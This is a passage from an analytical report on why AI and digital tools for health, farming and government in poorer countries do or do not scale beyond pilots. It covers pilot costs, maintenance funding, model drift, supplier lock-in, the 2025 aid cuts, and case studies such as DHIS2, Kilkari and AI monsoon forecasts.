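Eye screening has done much better since. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a test of the technology on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists caught 85%, and the rate of false alarms was about the same. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu has introduced AI eye screening on a large scale, and the trials in Bangladesh and Rwanda also had encouraging results. The early trouble in Thailand was therefore a poor guide to the technology's future, though it did show what clinics needed before they could use it.

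Poor internet connections still limit newer tools. *Using LLM for Real-Time Transcription and Summarization of Doctor-Patient Interactions into ePuskesmas* describes a 2024 Indonesian prototype that turns conversations at public health centres into electronic record entries. It could process a consultation of over five minutes in under 30 seconds, but it would stop working whenever a rural centre lost its connection. It also could not reliably distinguish the doctor's voice from the patient's.

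Developers can design around some of these limits. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* reports that many community health workers in rural Nigeria have no smartphone or internet access, so the trial lets them call an AI service from an ordinary phone. Reliability can also matter more than sophistication. The World Bank reports that in Mali, improving the reliability of a health workers' app more than doubled the chance that workers completed their minimum number of home visits.

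### How a pilot hides the gaps

A pilot can succeed despite these problems because its team brings its own equipment and cleans up the data by hand. Staff may type up paper registers, match patients with similar names, negotiate access to one phone company's data or hire linguists to correct translations. This work is legitimate, and some of it is good research practice. For example, the nurses who rejected badly written cases in the Rwandan language test made the comparison between models and clinicians fairer. But nobody would tidy health workers' questions before they reached a national service.

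Researchers often report a model's accuracy only for the cases it could process, so their results leave out much of the work of getting usable data. If a system is right about 90% of usable photographs, but 21% of photographs are unusable, it gives a correct answer for only 71% of patients (0.9 × 0.79). A pilot using the same software with good lamps, new cameras and a technician might have only 2% unusable photographs and give a correct answer for 88%.

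Before committing to a wider programme, a ministry can check whether clinics can run the service without the pilot team's support. For the last month of the pilot, the team could withdraw its helpers and equipment and leave the clinics to use their own phones, connections and records. The team would then report results for every patient who should have received the service, including those whose records were missing or whose recordings failed.

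## Who pays for and repairs the system after launch?

When the launch grant runs out, the ministry usually has to pay for the system and repair it, often with no money set aside for either. Over a system's life, recurrent costs such as staff, hosting, licences and repairs can exceed the launch cost. For example, a system that costs US$1 million to launch and US$250,000 a year to maintain would cost US$3 million over eight years. If a donor paid for the launch and the first two years of maintenance, it would cover half of that total, and the ministry would have to pay US$250,000 every year afterwards.

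Grants have closing dates, so they rarely pay for a system's later years. Governments use capital budgets to buy assets such as buildings and vehicles, not to pay a database administrator's salary. That leaves the ordinary yearly budget, which also has to cover nurses' salaries. Mukherjee, Sarker and Khanduja (2026), writing for the consultancy MSC, call short-term funding the most dangerous obstacle to scaling AI in health care. They want every pilot to include a costed plan for moving into the public budget well before the donor's money ends.

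A ministry may even have a financial reason to let the system decay. Suppose the ministry pays nothing after the second year, the system is barely usable by the end of the fourth, and a donor then funds a replacement on the same terms. Total spending over the eight years is still US$3 million, none of it from the ministry, but clinics have had a properly maintained system for only four of those years.

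### Funding a project or a team

Governments tend to buy technology as a project. Officials list the requirements, hire a large team of contractors, approve the result with little testing by real users, and leave maintenance underfunded. The system then gets worse until somebody pays to modernise it, usually at a higher price. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* takes this account from Jennifer Pahlka, an American writer on government technology.

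The alternative it describes, the product model, is to fund a small permanent team inside government that owns the system for as long as it exists. The team hires suppliers on smaller contracts and keeps improving the system as it learns how people use it. The team needs a stable budget line and a mandate that doesn't expire with a contract.

The World Bank also repeats a claim from practitioners that most government technology could deliver 85% of the required functions for 10% of the usual project cost if governments started small and improved it continuously. It gives no count to support these figures, and cutting the launch cost by 90% would cut the total cost by less if upkeep stayed the same. In the example above, a US$100,000 launch would lower the eight-year total by 30%, from US$3 million to US$2.1 million.

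Permanent teams can be hard to staff, because programmers can often earn far more at a bank or phone company than in a ministry. A ministry with 20 digital tools can't keep 20 teams, so each team would have to look after several tools. A team may also keep a useless tool going, because its members have little reason to recommend closing it. When a project's money ends, someone has to decide whether to continue. But a service that clinics depend on every day needs someone available to repair it. Uganda's top health official was asking for something like a permanent team when she urged the country to keep the technicians who had built its systems.

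### Why AI needs more upkeep

All software needs repair, but an AI system can get worse without any fault in the software. This decline, called model drift, happens when the data a model receives come to differ from the data it learned from. For example, if a clinic replaces its X-ray machine, the new images may be darker, and software that used to flag one image in seven may start flagging one in ten. Staff may not notice the change because the software keeps running.

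Suppliers also update their models and retire old ones, and the ministry then has to test the replacement. A new version may give the same X-ray a different score, so somebody has to decide again which scores count as suspicious. Garg, John and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, studied tuberculosis screening camps in Nigeria, where software scored each X-ray from 0.01 to 0.99. Raising the cut-off for suspicion from 0.30 to 0.50 would have reduced laboratory tests from 738 to 424 and confirmed cases from 81 to 76.

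Looking for drift costs money too. The cheapest method is to track the share of patients that the software flags and investigate any change, but that share also changes when the disease becomes more or less common. A better method is to examine a random sample of patients by other means, but the sample may need to be very large. In the Nigerian camps, staff confirmed tuberculosis in 1.6% of the people they screened, so a sample of 1,000 similar people would contain about 16 cases. Software that catches 90% of cases would miss one or two of them, and software that catches 80% would miss about three, a difference too small for a ministry to detect reliably.

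Few governments in poorer countries are ready to do this work. In the World Bank's survey, 80% of the low- and lower-middle-income governments that answered, or about 19 of 24, had only basic ways to evaluate AI's performance or none at all. "Basic" meant monitoring the rollout and counting use, which wouldn't reveal that a tool's advice had got worse if nurses kept consulting it as often. The true share could be higher, since the governments that didn't answer were probably less prepared.

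### Usage fees and free pilots

Many suppliers charge for AI by use, so a popular tool can exhaust its budget. AI Consult's model cost US$0.04 per patient in Kenya. At that rate, a budget of US$250,000 would cover 6.25 million visits, with nothing left for staff or repairs, and a country with 10 million visits a year would use it up in mid-August. Fees for language models have been falling, but the World Bank warns that firms are selling below cost to win customers and that the decline may not last.

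Software that runs on a clinic's own laptop avoids these fees and the cost of hosting, though the laptop still needs replacing eventually. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the most durable tuberculosis tools, including some in Pakistan and Bangladesh, worked this way. Their firm promotes small AI models of this kind.

An agency can become dependent on a supplier before it has bought anything. The supplier might offer a free pilot, or a donor might include the supplier's tool in an aid package. Over the next year, staff connect the tool to patient records, adjust its settings and correct its mistakes, and the supplier stores the results. The agency may be unable to take any of this to a competitor. Procurement officials haven't reviewed the arrangement, because the agency hasn't paid. The World Bank observes that by the time there is a formal contract, the agency has chosen its supplier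 "in all but name".

The supplier can then charge more. Suppose the country with 10 million visits pays US$400,000 a year, and switching to a competitor would cost US$600,000 in new connections and training. If the supplier raised its price by half and the competitor charged the old price, the ministry would need three years to recover the cost of switching.

The World Bank recommends applying procurement rules to these early arrangements as well as to the final contract. The government would own the logs and settings and be able to export them, and contracts would limit price rises and allow a new tender. The best time to ask for these terms is before the pilot starts, when the supplier still wants the customer. A small country may lack the bargaining power to get them alone, but several could buy together, as many already do with vaccines. Depending on a particular language model is less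 of a problem than depending on the system around it, because competing models can often do the same job.

### The cost of reading chest X-rays

Tuberculosis screening is one of the few uses of AI in poorer countries for which detailed costs have been published. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compares radiologists with two AI programs used in Indian public health facilities. In Maharashtra, a radiologist's reading of an X-ray cost about 100 rupees (US$1.21), while a reading by one of the programs, qXR, cost 30 rupees (US$0.36). Most of that was a fee per scan that included maintenance and support, so facilities had no separate bill for upkeep.

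Part of this saving doesn't reduce what the hospital spends. The researchers valued the radiologist's work at a tenth of a salary, for about 55 minutes of reading a day, but the hospital pays the full salary whether or not software reads the X-rays, and the software fee is an added expense. The hospital benefits if the radiologist spends that time on other patients, which seems likely in a country with about one radiologist per 100,000 people.

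The other program, Genki, cost only 22 rupees per scan in Chennai. That low figure depended on high volume, because most of the costs were fixed and each of the six centres using it screened about 15,600 people a year. A site with 2,731 patients, the number in the radiologist comparison group, would pay about 109 rupees per scan, slightly more than for a radiologist. The published total also appears to leave out a yearly server fee of 60,000 to 110,000 rupees per X-ray machine, which would add 4 to 7 rupees per scan in Chennai. Fixed prices suit busy programmes, and *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies* (Bashir, Kik and colleagues, 2022), a costing for Pakistan, found unlimited licences cheaper than paying for each image.

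The Indian prices came from the manufacturers, and the accuracy figures came from earlier studies of other patients. Cheaper software can also be less accurate. In *Cost effectiveness analysis of AI assisted chest X ray*, another program, DeepCxR, saved 51,330 rupees per 1,000 people screened compared with Indian radiologists, but it gave 318 false alarms to their 94 and missed 1.7 more cases of tuberculosis. It saved about 30,000 rupees for each additional case it missed.

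In India, the facilities were already taking X-rays. The Nigerian programme had to bring its own machine, which cost US$75,000, and a US$9,000 software licence to 66 camps for nomadic communities in 2022. Staff screened 5,297 people. Garg and colleagues then estimated what the camps would have cost, and how many cases they would have found, under different rules for choosing whom to test:

| Who gets a laboratory test | Tests | Confirmed cases | Total cost |
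|---|---|---|---|
| People with a cough lasting two weeks or more | 394 | 34 | US$40,740 |
| People with any symptom | 906 | 77 | US$48,939 |
| People whose X-ray the software flagged (cut-off 0.30) | 738 | 81 | US$61,424 |
| People with any symptom or a flagged X-ray | 1,021 | 85 | US$65,704 |

Asking people about any symptom and also X-raying them found eight more cases than asking alone. This cost another US$16,765, or about US$2,096 per additional case. Garg and colleagues still consider the combination cost-effective. Compared with testing only people who had coughed for two weeks, the combination found 51 more cases at about US$490 each. The software's value therefore depends heavily on how a country would screen people without it.

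The Nigerian estimate also leaves out long-term equipment maintenance. If servicing cost a tenth of the X-ray machine's price each year, the camps' share would add more than US$500 to the cost of each of the eight extra cases. In other ways, the study may understate the software's value for money. Many people with symptoms could not produce a good enough sputum sample, so the programme did not pay for tests it should have done, which made symptom screening look cheaper. X-rays can find tuberculosis in people without symptoms. These people made up about 10% of the cases that the software flagged in the camps, but 36% of cases in Nigeria's national survey, so X-ray screening might be better value in the general population.

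The price of each cartridge for the programme's laboratory tests included US$1.35 for servicing the testing machines, so maintenance money rose with use and needed no separate budget line. But this works only while somebody keeps buying supplies. In Kenya, machines of the same type stood idle in 2025 because clinics had run out of the necessary chemicals, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *The System is Folding in on Itself* (2025), a report on the effects of American aid cuts.

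### The 2025 aid cuts

Those cuts tested how far digital systems depended on outside upkeep. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* estimates that American health aid fell by 67% in 2025 and health aid from all sources by 22%. The World Health Organization asked 108 of its country offices about the effects, and more than 40% of countries reported disruption to health data systems, according to Peoples Gazette. That category included household surveys and laboratory networks as well as the databases that clinics report to.

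Whether a database stayed online seems to have depended more on who ran it than on its software. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data reports that DATIM, the American government's global database for its HIV programme, went offline almost overnight. An informal survey suggested that national health information systems owned by the countries stayed online. DATIM and many of the national systems run on DHIS2, so the software can't explain the difference. The survey came from the network that supports DHIS2, which has an interest in good news about it. DHIS2's developers, writing for ICTworks, said the national systems were online "for now" and warned that years of underfunding would leave them less useful and less secure.

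Kenya may have been an exception. UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV programme, noted media reports that people could not get national figures from the country's DHIS2 system. *Kenyan govt internal memo warns of 'domino effect' of US health cuts* (Jerving, 2025) reported that in March 2025 the health ministry warned the president that the cuts had left data systems vulnerable. Physicians for Human Rights also describes significant disruption to the health system's "digital backbone", but bases this on other organisations' reports. The 30 people it contacted talked mostly about medicines and staff.

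A national database can also stay online while clinics lose their connection to it. For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* (2026), Tantum, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 330 workers at 34 health facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025. Several said internet service paid for by USAID had stopped, which made electronic records harder to keep, and one said their facility was struggling to send reports on time. Representatives of 24 facilities reported effects of the cuts, most often the loss of staff, but the published list of those effects does not mention records or internet access. The researchers had no measurements from before the cuts and did not choose the facilities at random.

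Figures from Malawi are more encouraging. The AIDS research foundation amfAR found that 755 health facilities there, or 90% of those with American HIV support, had data for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Either reporting continued through the cuts or staff filled the gaps later. But the American government still allowed "life-saving" HIV work under a waiver, so Malawi doesn't show what would happen if all the money stopped.

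Household surveys did worse. The Demographic and Health Surveys, an American-funded programme covering more than 90 countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere, had largely halted by late March 2025, according to *When health data go dark*. Detailed accounts of damage to clinics' systems come mainly from Africa, and there is little evidence from Asia beyond the loss of these surveys. That loss matters for AI too, because without surveys a ministry would find it harder to notice who is missing from its records.

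Most of this evidence dates from the first few months after the cuts, which is too early to show the effects of neglected maintenance. UNAIDS estimated that one country needed more than US$711,500 to support its electronic medical records and strengthen its national health information system. If a ministry in that position finds only half the money, its database may well stay online, but with fewer technicians, older software and delayed reports.

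## Which systems did reach national scale, and why?

The digital systems that reached national scale did so at very different speeds. The DHIS2 health information system took nearly two decades, India's phone services for mothers and health workers took about eight years, and AI monsoon forecasts took only a year or two after their first large pilot. All of them could add users cheaply through channels that governments already had. Their other shared traits, such as government ownership and simple technology, also appear in many failures.

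### DHIS2

DHIS2, the software behind Uganda's health statistics, grew out of a research project. In 1994 the University of Oslo and the University of the Western Cape began helping South African health districts manage their own data, according to DHIS2's *The History of HISP*. HISP, the Health Information Systems Programme, is the network that still develops the software. The University of Oslo's *DHIS2 Overview* explains that the early versions, which ran on the desktop database Microsoft Access, were hard to expand because someone had to install the program on every machine and keep the information up to date. A retrospective by HISP members in the *Proceedings of the 17th Scandinavian Conference on Health Informatics* (2019) dates the second generation, DHIS2, to 2005, so an evaluator who visited a year earlier might have concluded that the project had stalled.

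The project behind DHIS2, a health data system, was 17 years old when Uganda began its national rollout in 2011. According to the DHIS2 website, governments in more than 80 low- and middle-income countries now use it as their main system for health data, and the total is more than 100 countries with programmes run by non-profits included. A team at the University of Oslo manages the core software, and 24 local groups help ministries set it up and adapt it.

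Norway has funded the project from the beginning. By 2022 the Global Fund, the Gates Foundation, American government agencies and others were also funding it, and together the funders invested more than US$21 million that year, according to the University of Oslo's *HISP Strategy*. That is about US$260,000 for each country with a national system, probably much less than each would spend to develop and maintain similar software on its own. The OECD thinks flexible funding helped because it let the project advance in small steps.

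Ministries run their national systems, but donors still pay for much of the work. According to HISP's strategy for 2026–2028, aid cuts have opened funding gaps for national systems and made the core software harder to finance. DHIS2 has lasted for 30 years and spread widely, but it still depends on aid.

### Kilkari and Mobile Academy

BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, designed three phone services in the Indian state of Bihar between 2011 and 2013. Mobile Academy was an audio training course for frontline health workers. Kilkari called pregnant women and new mothers each week with recorded health advice. Mobile Kunji combined recorded advice with a deck of printed cards for health workers to use when visiting families. *Ten lessons learnt* (Chamberlain, Dutt and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually frank account of what happened next, although several of the people who wrote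 it worked for the charity.

The charity first tried charging users. From 2012 it shared revenue with six mobile phone companies, which under the usual terms kept 80–90%. About 50,000 health workers paid to complete the course, and nearly 169,000 families subscribed to Kilkari at about one US cent a week. Even if all those families had subscribed at once, they would have paid only about US$1,700 a week in total, and the charity would have received at most US$340 of it. Digital advertising and phone shops mostly reached young men, so the charity had to find mothers through expensive face-to-face marketing.

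The charity had started this experiment with three and a half years of donor money left, so it had time to change course. The government agreed to pay for the calls and negotiated a cheaper rate with a single phone company. The team connected Kilkari to government databases of pregnancies and births, and could then enrol millions of women automatically without marketing. By April 2019, when the national government took over both services, Kilkari had reached 10 million subscribers and 206,000 health workers had completed Mobile Academy.

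Running Kilkari nationally required several compromises:

- Families still received only one call a week, as in Bihar, because a second would have doubled the cost of calls.
- Calls went out from 08:00 to 20:30 to keep the phone lines busy, whereas the pilot had called at the times of day women preferred.
- Women across the Hindi-speaking states heard the same simplified Hindi, even if they spoke another language or dialect at home.
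- Some calls contained several pieces of advice, although tests in Bihar had found that one was easier to remember.

The pilot had also run alongside mass media and community work that the government did not expand with it, so any benefit measured in Bihar may be a poor guide to the benefit of the national service. The subscriber count is a poor measure of how many mothers were listening, because the phone numbers in the government databases often belonged to male relatives, and rural people changed SIM cards frequently. The telecoms regulator had exempted the service from its usual consent rules, so some families mistook the unexpected calls for spam.

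Ama Krushi, a phone service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha, is better evidence that use can keep growing after a handover. It began sending advice in 2018 and had about 3 million users when the state government took full ownership in 2022. It has since passed 7 million, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, and a randomised evaluation found that it improved harvests. Such services can cost as little as US$0.15 per farmer a year.

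### Monsoon forecasts

Indian farmers have to decide what to plant, and how much, before they know when the rains will come. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) notes that most public forecasts covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip. University of Chicago researchers had earlier given local forecasts to about 250 villages and found that farmers changed their plans in response. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that a 2024 pilot texted forecasts of total seasonal rainfall to 8.6 million farmers in five states. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers in 13 states AI forecasts of when the rains would start.

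The researchers compared how well six AI weather models would have predicted past monsoons. They chose one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then combined them with more than a century of Indian rainfall records to produce probabilities for when the rains would start in each area, up to four weeks ahead. The non-profit Precision Development tested the wording with farmers, and the ministry sent the messages every week through its existing text-message platform. Farmers didn't need a smartphone or experience with AI.

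The 2025 monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for almost three weeks. The AI forecast predicted the pause, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. The tests on past monsoons are better evidence of accuracy than one good season.

The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) puts the cost of sending the forecasts at less than US$0.005 per farmer, or less than US$190,000 for all 38 million. Michael Kremer, who co-directs the Chicago forecasting initiative, estimated that farmers probably gained more than US$100 for every dollar the government invested. If sending the messages was the government's only cost, a hundredfold return would require an average gain of only 50 cents per farmer. Trials have found gains of up to US$141, and one farmer in 280 gaining that much would be enough to reach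 this average. However, Kremer made the estimate before surveys could show how many farmers had read the messages or acted on them, and the sending cost excludes the research. Funders of that research included the Gates Foundation and the University of Chicago, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026).

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI model. Sanjeeb Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it covers 3,196 blocks (sub-districts) in 15 states and one union territory, and that farmers will get its forecasts through the agriculture ministry's systems. In Telangana, farmers can also get them by WhatsApp with support from a non-profit, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. A permanent national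 agency now makes the forecasts, which is a good sign, but two seasons are too few to show that the service will last.

| System | From first trial to national use | Who paid | Who owns it | Existing channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHIS2 | Began in 1994, rebuilt from 2005, in every Ugandan district by 2012 | Norway from the start, later joined by other donors | Ministries run national systems; the University of Oslo manages the core software | Clinics' routine reports |
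| Kilkari and Mobile Academy | Designed in Bihar in 2011–13, handed to the national government in 2019 | Donors and, for a time, users; then the government | National health ministry | Ordinary phones and government databases |
| Monsoon forecasts | Large text-message pilot in 2024, 38 million farmers in 2025 | Donors and a university for research; the ministry for sending messages | Agriculture ministry, with the weather department making its own forecasts from 2026 | The ministry's text-message platform |

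### AI inside government

Kenya's courts introduced mediation in 2016 to reduce their case backlog. Court officers arranged mediators by phone and kept records in spreadsheets, and finding a mediator for a new case could take 10 days. The judiciary then set up a digital platform, Cadaster. Its records showed that assigning cases by hand was causing bottlenecks, so the judiciary worked with researchers on an algorithm that suggests a mediator based on accreditation, availability and past results. Court officers still make the final choice.

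Cadaster now helps assign more than 10,000 cases a year among more than 1,500 mediators, and most cases get a mediator within a day. Some of the time saved may be due to the platform rather than the algorithm, since officers no longer search through spreadsheets. The World Bank also reports that the algorithm is projected to eventually raise the share of cases resolved by up to 8%.

Back-office tools like this are easier to expand because they have few users and draw on records the agency already keeps in one place. If a tool takes a day to learn, training 20 analysts takes 20 days of staff time, while training 50,000 nurses takes 50,000 days. The nurses also need devices and network connections. Once a central model works, covering another district may cost very little if its records are good enough.

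Predictive models help only if someone acts on their results. Researchers have built models that predict which Brazilian municipalities are at high risk of corruption and which firms are likely to have workplace injuries, but the World Bank notes that authorities have not yet used them for enforcement. A small team can run such a model for a whole country, but this achieves nothing if there are no inspectors to follow up.

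Tax authorities have large central databases and were among the earlier adopters of AI. In high-income countries, the share using it rose from about a third in 2018 to 62% in 2023, according to a chart in the World Bank's report. The text beside the chart gives 62% as the share "around the world", which appears to be a mistake, because no income group on the chart is above 62% and the poorer groups are well below it. If 40% of tax authorities outside high-income countries used AI, the share across all 136 countries in the sample would be about 48%.

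The text's figure for virtual assistants, 56% of all agencies, has the same problem. The text puts the share in low- and lower-middle-income countries at nearly 30%, so about two-thirds of the other agencies would need to have one, but the highest share for any group on the chart is 58%. Forecasters should therefore not use either figure as a worldwide rate, let alone apply it to poorer countries.

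These figures also measure how many agencies use AI, not how much they use it. An agency with a little-used chatbot counts the same as South Africa's revenue service, whose automated system completed 5.8 million tax assessments in 2025.

### What procurement contracts show

The World Bank used GPT-5 to search more than six million government contracts for purchases of AI. It found that 88.7% of the AI systems served internal government functions. Predictive systems and optimisation systems, which look for the best way to allocate something, together made up 78.5%, and only 7.6% used generative AI.

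About 80% of the roughly 15,800 AI contracts came from high-income countries, but even in low- and lower-middle-income countries, 1,640 of 1,825 contracts (90%) were for back-office systems. Some of these were for surveillance, so a system can spread without benefiting citizens.

Contract records miss a lot of AI use. The 2025 monsoon forecasts relied on free models and university researchers, so they may not appear as an AI purchase. The records can also miss free pilots, AI features added to software an agency already owns, and chatbots that staff use on their own. A contract for six analysts counts the same as one for 60,000 teachers, and a signed contract doesn't prove that anyone used the system. Much of the missing use probably involves generative AI and frontline staff, so the 7.6% is likely too low an estimate of generative AI's share of use. The records are much better evidence of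 what governments have chosen to pay for.

### Testing the explanations against failures

Advice on scaling often comes from studying successes, which can't show whether a feature they share made success more likely. *Best practices in scaling digital health in low and middle income countries* (Labrique, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2018) draws on case studies from a meeting in Ghana and recommends simple technology, alignment with government policy, long-term funding and suitable infrastructure. Suppose 80 of 100 pilots use simple technology, and eight of them succeed, along with two of the other 20. Simple technology would appear in 80% of the successes, even though one pilot in ten succeeded with or without it.

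Simple technology does not guarantee success. In November 2018, Labrique and colleagues praised Mobile Kunji as an example of a system that scaled up quickly because it was simple. Five months later, the Indian government took over Kilkari and Mobile Academy but not Mobile Kunji. The text-message services in Samoa and Tanzania also used simple technology, and they failed.

Government ownership is also not enough. Ghana's district assemblies owned the telecentres that closed, and Tanzania's government launched the Mwananchi portal and later abandoned it. Ownership can also help a harmful system spread. The Dutch tax administration had its own data and legal powers when its automated system wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud between 2015 and 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

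Patient funding helped DHIS2, and it gave Kilkari time to recover from a failed business model. Mobile Kunji, however, was not adopted nationally, even though health workers in Bihar used it for seven years. The monsoon forecasts expanded quickly, but they depended on 125 years of rain-gauge records and on AI models that other organisations had already built.

The case for using an existing channel is stronger because it rests partly on comparisons between successes and failures. American cities were far more likely to adopt a tested message if they already sent a version of it, and innovations in USAID's venture fund were more likely to reach a million people if they used existing distribution networks and cost little per person. An existing channel doesn't guarantee that a tool works. The Bangladeshi cash programme could use existing phone records, but they didn't reliably identify poor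 people. A system can also reach national scale without automatic enrolment. MomConnect, South Africa's national message service for pregnant women, enrols them in person at clinics, which takes staff time.

Kilkari and Mobile Kunji are useful to compare because they had the same designers and began in the same state. According to Chamberlain and colleagues, Mobile Kunji had a significant effect on several health outcomes and had spread to two more states. But to adopt it nationally, the government would have had to print and distribute cards to a million health workers, give each at least a day of training and pay for their calls. Officials also expected smartphone tools to make it obsolete. Kilkari required little more than calling numbers already in a government database. The cost and effort of adding the next million users seem to have mattered more to the government than evidence of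 benefit.

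## Does direct use of chatbots bypass the pilot problem?

Chatbots can reach people without a pilot, but direct use changes how individuals work much more than it changes public services. A nurse in Kampala can use ChatGPT on a phone without a donor first funding a trial or a ministry later finding money to continue it. If enough people do this, the record of failed pilots could be as misleading about the spread of AI as the World Bank's failed access projects were about the spread of mobile phones.

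Firms in some poorer countries have already adopted AI quickly. In a World Bank survey of formal firms with at least five employees, fewer than 5% of those in Kenya and Nigeria used AI in 2022. By 2025 about 40% did, roughly the same share as in the United States. The survey asked when each firm first used any AI, so it counts firms that have only tried a chatbot the same as firms that depend on one. It also left out informal businesses, where many Kenyans and Nigerians work. Still, few of the firms that adopted AI probably needed a donor's project to do so.

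### Comparing ChatGPT with the steam engine

The World Bank compares ChatGPT with earlier technologies to argue that AI is spreading quickly. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch in November 2022.

The first three figures are adoption lags, but the last is a share of world traffic, which can be high even when few people use the technology. Middle-income countries have about six billion people and high-income countries about 1.4 billion. If each group supplies half the traffic, the average person in a high-income country uses ChatGPT more than four times as much as the average person in a middle-income country. The ChatGPT figure also leaves out low-income countries, where earlier technologies often arrived last. And ChatGPT spread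 quickly partly because it runs on existing phones and networks, which were put in place during the internet's slow spread.

The World Bank also makes a fairer comparison by measuring how long each technology took to reach 3% of the population in developing countries after reaching 3% in rich ones. The internet took six years and ChatGPT took five months. That is a real change, though "developing countries" here includes countries as different as Brazil and Burundi.

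Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, estimated that only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries were using ChatGPT in April 2025, 29 months after its launch. Rich countries had passed 3% of their whole population in about a month, so low-income countries were already more than two years behind, and the lag was still growing. The share in low-income countries had grown by 161% in a year, but another year of such growth would have brought it to only 1.8%.

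The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts low-income countries' share of ChatGPT use at less than 1%. Liu and colleagues estimate it at 0.2%, although these countries have about 8% of the world's people. They counted about 700,000 users in these countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries' share reached half within six months of ChatGPT's launch but had fallen to a little over 40% by mid-2025.

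### Who uses chatbots, and where

Three AI companies also publish research on who uses their products. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) adjusts data collected by Microsoft software for each country's devices, internet access and population. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age people. OpenAI's researchers studied ChatGPT users and 1.5 million anonymised conversations, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening*.

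| Source | What it counts | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Estimated ChatGPT users per internet user, April 2025 | 24% in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle, 4.7% in lower-middle, 0.7% in low | AI built into other apps, and firms' direct connections to models |
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64 who used any generative AI product, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% in the Global North, 15.4% in the Global South | How often people used it, and for what |
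| Anthropic | Claude use relative to working-age population (1 = proportional), 2025 | Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27, Nigeria 0.2 | Every other chatbot |
| OpenAI's research, as the World Bank summarises it | ChatGPT users up to July 2025 | About 10% of the world's adults | Every other chatbot |

Estimates of AI use in poorer countries differ widely. Microsoft's figure for the Global South in the first half of 2025 was 13.1% of working-age people, while Liu and colleagues found about 5% of internet users in middle-income countries. Microsoft counts more products and groups countries differently, but the number of users in poorer countries could still easily be uncertain by a factor of two. Microsoft's technical paper, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), notes that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States, so there is little to check either estimate against.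 Even estimates from the same traffic data can differ. Liu and colleagues' figures for April 2025 imply 24 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones, whereas the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts the ratio at nearly 50 for May.

On Microsoft's figures, the North's lead in AI use grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's hardly moved, from 1.75 to 1.79. Some countries in the South are well above its average, such as South Africa at 23.1%, according to IT-Online. The share of people using AI has risen by 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia since the first half of 2025, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft thinks better support for local languages is one reason for Asia's growth.

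Anthropic's researchers found no evidence that countries with low Claude use are catching up or that high-use countries are pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. That finding conflicts with the headline's description of the divide as widening. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to have 0.7% higher use. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much. But Claude had about one visit for every 46 to ChatGPT in April 2025, so these patterns may not hold for chatbots in general.

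OpenAI's research looks more encouraging. Digital Watch reports that adoption grew more than four times as fast in low- and middle-income countries as in wealthier ones. But a country that grows fast from a tiny base can still fall further behind. In Liu and colleagues' data, the share of internet users on ChatGPT grew four times as fast in low-income countries as in high-income ones, but it rose by only 0.4 percentage points in low-income countries, compared with 7 in high-income ones. The two sources conflict on middle-income countries, where Liu and colleagues found slower growth than in rich countries. OpenAI's count is probably the better one for ChatGPT, because OpenAI can see its own accounts.

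The few users in low-income countries made about 12 visits a month, compared with eight in rich countries, and stayed longer each time. Liu and colleagues suggest that many are students, freelancers and professionals, and that some ask questions on behalf of people without access. Other evidence also points to study and skilled work. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that coursework is most common in the lowest-income countries, and that coding makes up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. In an earlier study of global traffic, Liu and Wang found that visits fell by 40% at weekends. This evidence gives a health ministry little reason to assume that its rural nurses are among these users.

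### Newer technologies arrived sooner but spread less evenly

The World Bank cites *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) as a source for its historical lags. The paper found that lags between rich and poor countries had shrunk over two centuries, but that the gap in how much countries used each technology had grown.

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries. For each technology and country, they plotted use relative to the size of the economy, such as telephone lines divided by GDP, on a logarithmic scale. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but their positions differ. If telephones reached one country in 1890 and another in 1930, the second country's curve lies 40 years to the right, which is its extra adoption lag. If the second country also has half as many lines for each dollar of GDP at the same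 stage, its curve lies lower, and the economists call this vertical difference the intensity of use.

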